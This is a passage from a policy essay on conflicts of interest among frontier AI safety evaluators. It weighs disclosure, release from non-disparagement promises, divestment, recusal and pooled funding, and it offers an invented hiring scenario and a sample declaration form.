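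Defenders of disclosure can reply that the form should ask about more than shares, and should list what it leaves out. This would help careful readers, but others will stop reading at the word "none", and no form can capture every friendship.

A better reply is that disclosure doesn't have to rely on readers. An ethics officer who learns of the shares before the work starts can give the job to someone else, so nobody has to estimate how biased the report is. She can also read the contracts. For shares, the case for telling an ethics officer is therefore much stronger than the case for telling the public. For a promise not to criticise, both cases are strong, because the officer can ask the company to release the evaluator from it, and readers can take it into account when interpreting the evaluator's silence.

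Ethics officers can fail too. Emory accepted Charles Nemeroff's promise to limit his fees and didn't check whether he kept it. Some public disclosure is worthwhile even if few readers use it well, because it gives journalists and rivals a chance to notice what ethics officers missed.

### The gain exceeds the cost

**Scarce experts.** Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. Some might leave rather than publish their finances. Suppose 120 of 300 evaluators have ties that a disclosure rule covers, and one in ten of those 120 leaves. The field would lose 12 people, or 4%. A rule that banned everyone with such ties would remove all 120, or 40%, if none of them could end their ties.

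Scarcity is therefore a better argument against bans than against disclosure. But it remains a problem, because the 12 might include the only people outside a company who understand one of its systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work on an audit that someone else leads. They recognise that the leader might be a front for the person with the tie, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that research on financial auditing has linked to better results.

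**Political opponents.** A declaration gives critics something to quote. Gyges based part of the case against METR on METR's own sentence about its staff's social ties, and an organisation that had said nothing would have been harder to attack. Evaluators who disclose are therefore at a disadvantage if others stay silent.

One reason to make disclosure mandatory is that evaluators who voluntarily disclose a tie can look worse than those who keep quiet. Requiring everyone to answer the same questions removes that disadvantage. Hiding a tie can also do more damage in the end than disclosing it, as Epoch found with FrontierMath.

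Declarations can also be brief and matter-of-fact. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should carry out its frontier AI law, lists its contributors with one-line footnotes on their job changes. One member of the writing group is now at Anthropic and one adviser is now at OpenAI. The footnotes don't include the dates when either began discussing the new job, which a reader might want to know.

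A government could still misuse a public register. In a dispute with one AI company, it could search the register for that company's former employees and remove them all. The White House found out about Collin Burns's old job without a register, but a register would make it easier to do the same with a hundred junior testers. The US practice of keeping junior officials' forms confidential reduces this risk, but it also prevents the public from checking them. An inspector outside the official's own department should therefore be able to check them.

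Requiring an evaluator's husband to disclose his finances raises a privacy concern, because she chose the job and he may not have agreed to the disclosure. But if he owns $3 million of OpenAI shares, a rule that ignored them would miss a large household interest. It would also let couples avoid disclosure by moving assets from one spouse to the other.

The ethics officer needs to know about the husband's shares, but the public needs to know only that the evaluator stayed out of work on OpenAI because of a household interest. In a field this small, some people will guess whose interest it is. A vaguer note would better protect the husband's privacy, but readers couldn't tell whether she had stepped aside over shares, a friendship or an old quarrel. Some loss of privacy is therefore unavoidable, and a couple who can't accept it may have to turn down the work.

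**Breach of contract.** Some people have signed agreements that forbid them from revealing that the agreements exist. A law could fix this by making such a secrecy clause unenforceable against anyone who tells an ethics officer about the agreement's existence. California already overrides contracts that stop certain staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Companies are used to writing exceptions for such rights into their contracts. For example, OpenAI's exit agreement included a promise not to bring legal claims, but exempted claims before government agencies that the law doesn't let employees waive.

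Private bodies such as the AI Evaluator Forum can't override a contract that forbids disclosure. They could refuse to accept an evaluator until the company lets her disclose her ties, but the company could then keep an awkward former employee out of the field by withholding permission. It would be fairer for the forum to ask the company itself, and to name the company publicly if it refuses to answer.

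### Three candidates for one evaluation

Suppose a government institute needs someone to lead an evaluation of whether an unreleased model from Tarnwell, an invented AI company, could help people carry out cyberattacks. The institute will give the full report to a minister and publish a shorter version. It has three equally skilled candidates:

- **Ruth** used to work at Tarnwell. She has sold her shares, but promised never to criticise the company.
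- **Simon** also used to work there. He is free to criticise Tarnwell but owns $2 million of its shares.
- **Tess** has never worked there. She has signed an agreement to protect Tarnwell's trade secrets, which lets the company remove technical details from her report but not block it.

Tess is the best choice. Her agreement does limit her, but Ruth and Simon would have to sign the same one to see the model, and each would bring a second tie as well. Disclosure is enough for Tess as long as she can tell readers what Tarnwell removed and whether it mattered.

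The choice between Ruth and Simon is harder and depends on the work. If the evaluation consists of running fixed tests and publishing every result, Ruth may be safer, because she has no money at stake and a table of scores isn't obviously disparagement. If the job involves judging ambiguous runs, Simon's shares could make him lenient, while Ruth's promise wouldn't directly affect her scoring. But Simon could later tell a journalist or a parliamentary committee whether Tarnwell was careless, which Ruth's promise prevents her from doing.

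A damning report from either Simon or Ruth is more credible than usual, since Simon would lose money by it and Ruth would risk a lawsuit. A favourable report from Simon is weak evidence of safety. Ruth's scores may be good evidence, but readers can infer very little from the absence of criticism in her summary.

If the institute hired both Simon and Ruth, each could make up for the other's tie only if it agreed in advance to publish her scores next to his. Simon could speak for the project while Ruth checked his scores, but if he presented the results too favourably, she would know and couldn't say so in public. Publishing both sets of scores would make the disagreement visible without her having to criticise anybody.

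Removing the ties would be easier. Ruth needs a release, and Tarnwell could give her one in an afternoon by letter, signed by both sides if her contract requires it. If Tarnwell refuses, she should not lead the evaluation, and the institute should ask why the company wants to hold her to the promise. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company denies them access without adequate justification. The same principle seems reasonable here, although a refusal might only mean that Tarnwell's lawyers are cautious.

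Simon needs to sell his shares before the evaluation starts or step aside from leading it. If a lock-up prevents the sale, he has to step aside. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but let other team members own shares if they disclose them. So Simon could build the test environment while Tess scores the runs and writes the conclusions.

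If Simon owned only $5,000 of shares, a 0.5% fall in the price would cost him $25, and telling the ethics officer would probably be enough. Reducing what Ruth got for signing would not make a similar difference, because her promise never to criticise Tarnwell would still apply in full.

### Pooled funding

Release, divestment and recusal all deal with one person's ties. They don't help if the whole organisation depends on fees from the company it evaluates. In other industries, according to Brundage and colleagues, regulators and professional bodies often start to worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. AI evaluators will find it hard to stay below those levels because there are few frontier AI companies. An evaluator with six clients must get at least a sixth of its fees, about 17%, from one of them.

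Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund, which chooses and pays the evaluators. The best evidence for this arrangement comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors. Some audits cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator over two years. They took 473 industrial plants and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

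- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to get honest reports.

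Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that incentives caused much of the problem, rather than a shortage of honest people. It also counts against relying on rules of conduct alone. Gujarat already had plenty of such rules, including one that barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and one that allowed them to lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

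The old system is also a problem for the argument for disclosure, because everybody knew that the plants paid their auditors. The regulator reasonably discounted the reports so heavily that it hardly used them, but it still lacked reliable information. A report can be worthless even to readers who know about a conflict of interest and correct for it perfectly.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they couldn't measure how much the pooled money contributed. The repeat visits may have mattered more. 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluations, reports that the regulator responded to the findings by changing its rules to make audits independent.

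Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie suggested an AI version in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which they estimate would come to about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit might cost $1 million or more, so a $10 million contribution could pay for up to ten.

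Pooled funding would matter more for Apollo Research than for METR. Apollo charges companies for its work, so a pool would end its direct financial dependence on them. METR takes no fees and would gain mainly if the fund paid for the model use it now gets free. Both would still depend on the companies for access. In Gujarat, a plant had to admit the auditor it was assigned, but an AI company could turn away an evaluator it disliked unless a prior agreement or the law required it to admit whomever the fund chose.

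Checking is also harder in AI than in pollution auditing, where a second agency can measure the same chimney a week later and compare the numbers. If two teams run the same AI evaluation and disagree about an ambiguous run, neither is clearly wrong. The people the fund selects might still own shares in an AI company or have promised not to criticise one, so the fund would need their declarations before assigning them.

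Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way to pay for audits. They mention insurers, regulators, business customers and industry levies as possible sources of funding, and find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an ethics officer | The institution's ignorance | The tie, and the public's ignorance | Some privacy and staff time |
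| Telling the public | Readers' ignorance | The tie | More privacy, and possible political misuse |
| Release | The promise not to criticise | Shares, loyalty and trade secrets | The company loses its protection from criticism |
| Divestment | The motive from shares | Loyalty, friendships and promises | Delay, tax and lost future gains |
| Recusal | The person's influence on one evaluation | The tie itself | Lost expertise |
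| Pooled funding | Dependence on the tested company's fees | Staff's own ties, and dependence on access | $10–50 million per company in the Tech Policy Press proposal |

### Whether a better remedy makes disclosure pointless

Most of these remedies require disclosure to somebody first. An ethics officer has to know about an evaluator's shares before ordering their sale, and about a promise before asking a company to release someone from it.

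The main exception would be a law that cancelled any promise not to criticise an AI company if the person who made it evaluates or regulates one. Nobody would have to declare anything, and the law would help people who had forgotten what they signed. If legislators can pass it, they should prefer it to a disclosure rule. But some evaluators, like Beth Barnes, want a reputation for keeping agreements, so they might keep their promises anyway. Knowing who has signed would therefore help until such a law exists, and perhaps for a while afterwards.

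A strict ban on owning shares would make public disclosure of them less important, because readers could assume that a lead evaluator has none, though somebody would still have to check. Confidentiality agreements have no obvious replacement, since companies will always have some secrets that evaluators need to see and the public shouldn't.

### A model declaration

Suppose the institute chooses Tess to lead the evaluation and Simon to build the test environment. Simon's declaration could look like this:

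| Line | What the public sees | What only the ethics officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Simon Hale built the test environment. He did not score runs or write conclusions. | Nothing further |
| Company | Tarnwell, which developed the model | Nothing further |
| Tie and dates | Research engineer at Tarnwell, March 2021 to June 2026 | His employment contract and exit papers |
| Value band | Tarnwell shares worth $1 million to $5 million | 40,000 shares, worth $2 million on October 1, 2026; no options |
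| Household | The ethics officer reviewed household interests and required no action. | His wife owns $9,000 of shares in one of Tarnwell's suppliers. |
| Limits on speech | He has never promised not to criticise an AI company. He must keep Tarnwell's training methods and security confidential until 2031. | The full confidentiality agreement |
| Rights to redact | Tarnwell could remove confidential information but not block the report. It removed two passages, and neither affected the conclusions. | A description of both passages |
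| Future work | He is not discussing a job with any AI company. He will report any job or payment from one until November 2028. | Nothing further |
| Action taken | He stayed out of scoring and will sell his shares by May 31, 2027. | His instructions to his broker |
| Checked by | The institute's ethics officer, against Tarnwell's records, on October 2 and November 27, 2026 | Tarnwell's reply |

Readers don't need the exact value of his shares, because they would hardly treat $2 million differently from $2.4 million. The officer needs the exact value to apply a limit and confirm the sale. The line about limits on his speech is public even though his answer is "never", because a specific denial lets readers take his opinions of Tarnwell at face value.

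If he had promised not to criticise Tarnwell, that line would have to state when he made the promise, whether it exempts safety concerns, and whether Tarnwell had released him from it. A reader needs all three to know how much to infer from his silence. The text of the contract could stay with the officer.

A personal form would miss some of the organisation's ties. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Employees who own shares in their evaluation company could gain a great deal from such a sale without owning any shares in OpenAI. Each evaluation therefore needs a second, shorter declaration covering the organisation's investors, its largest clients and donors, free model use, and any merger or takeover talks.

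The line stating who checked the declaration may matter most. For its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce agreed that OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and may screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI is well placed to find ties because it knows who used to work there and what they signed. But it has little reason to object to an evaluator who is too friendly, and it could use the same screening to keep out one who is too critical. Companies should supply the records and let someone else do the screening.

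That person needs some power over people who give false answers. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that professional bodies keep public registers of the people who assess AI systems, hear complaints and tips from whistleblowers, and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. A body like this could correct an honest mistake on Simon's form and remove him from the register for a deliberate lie.
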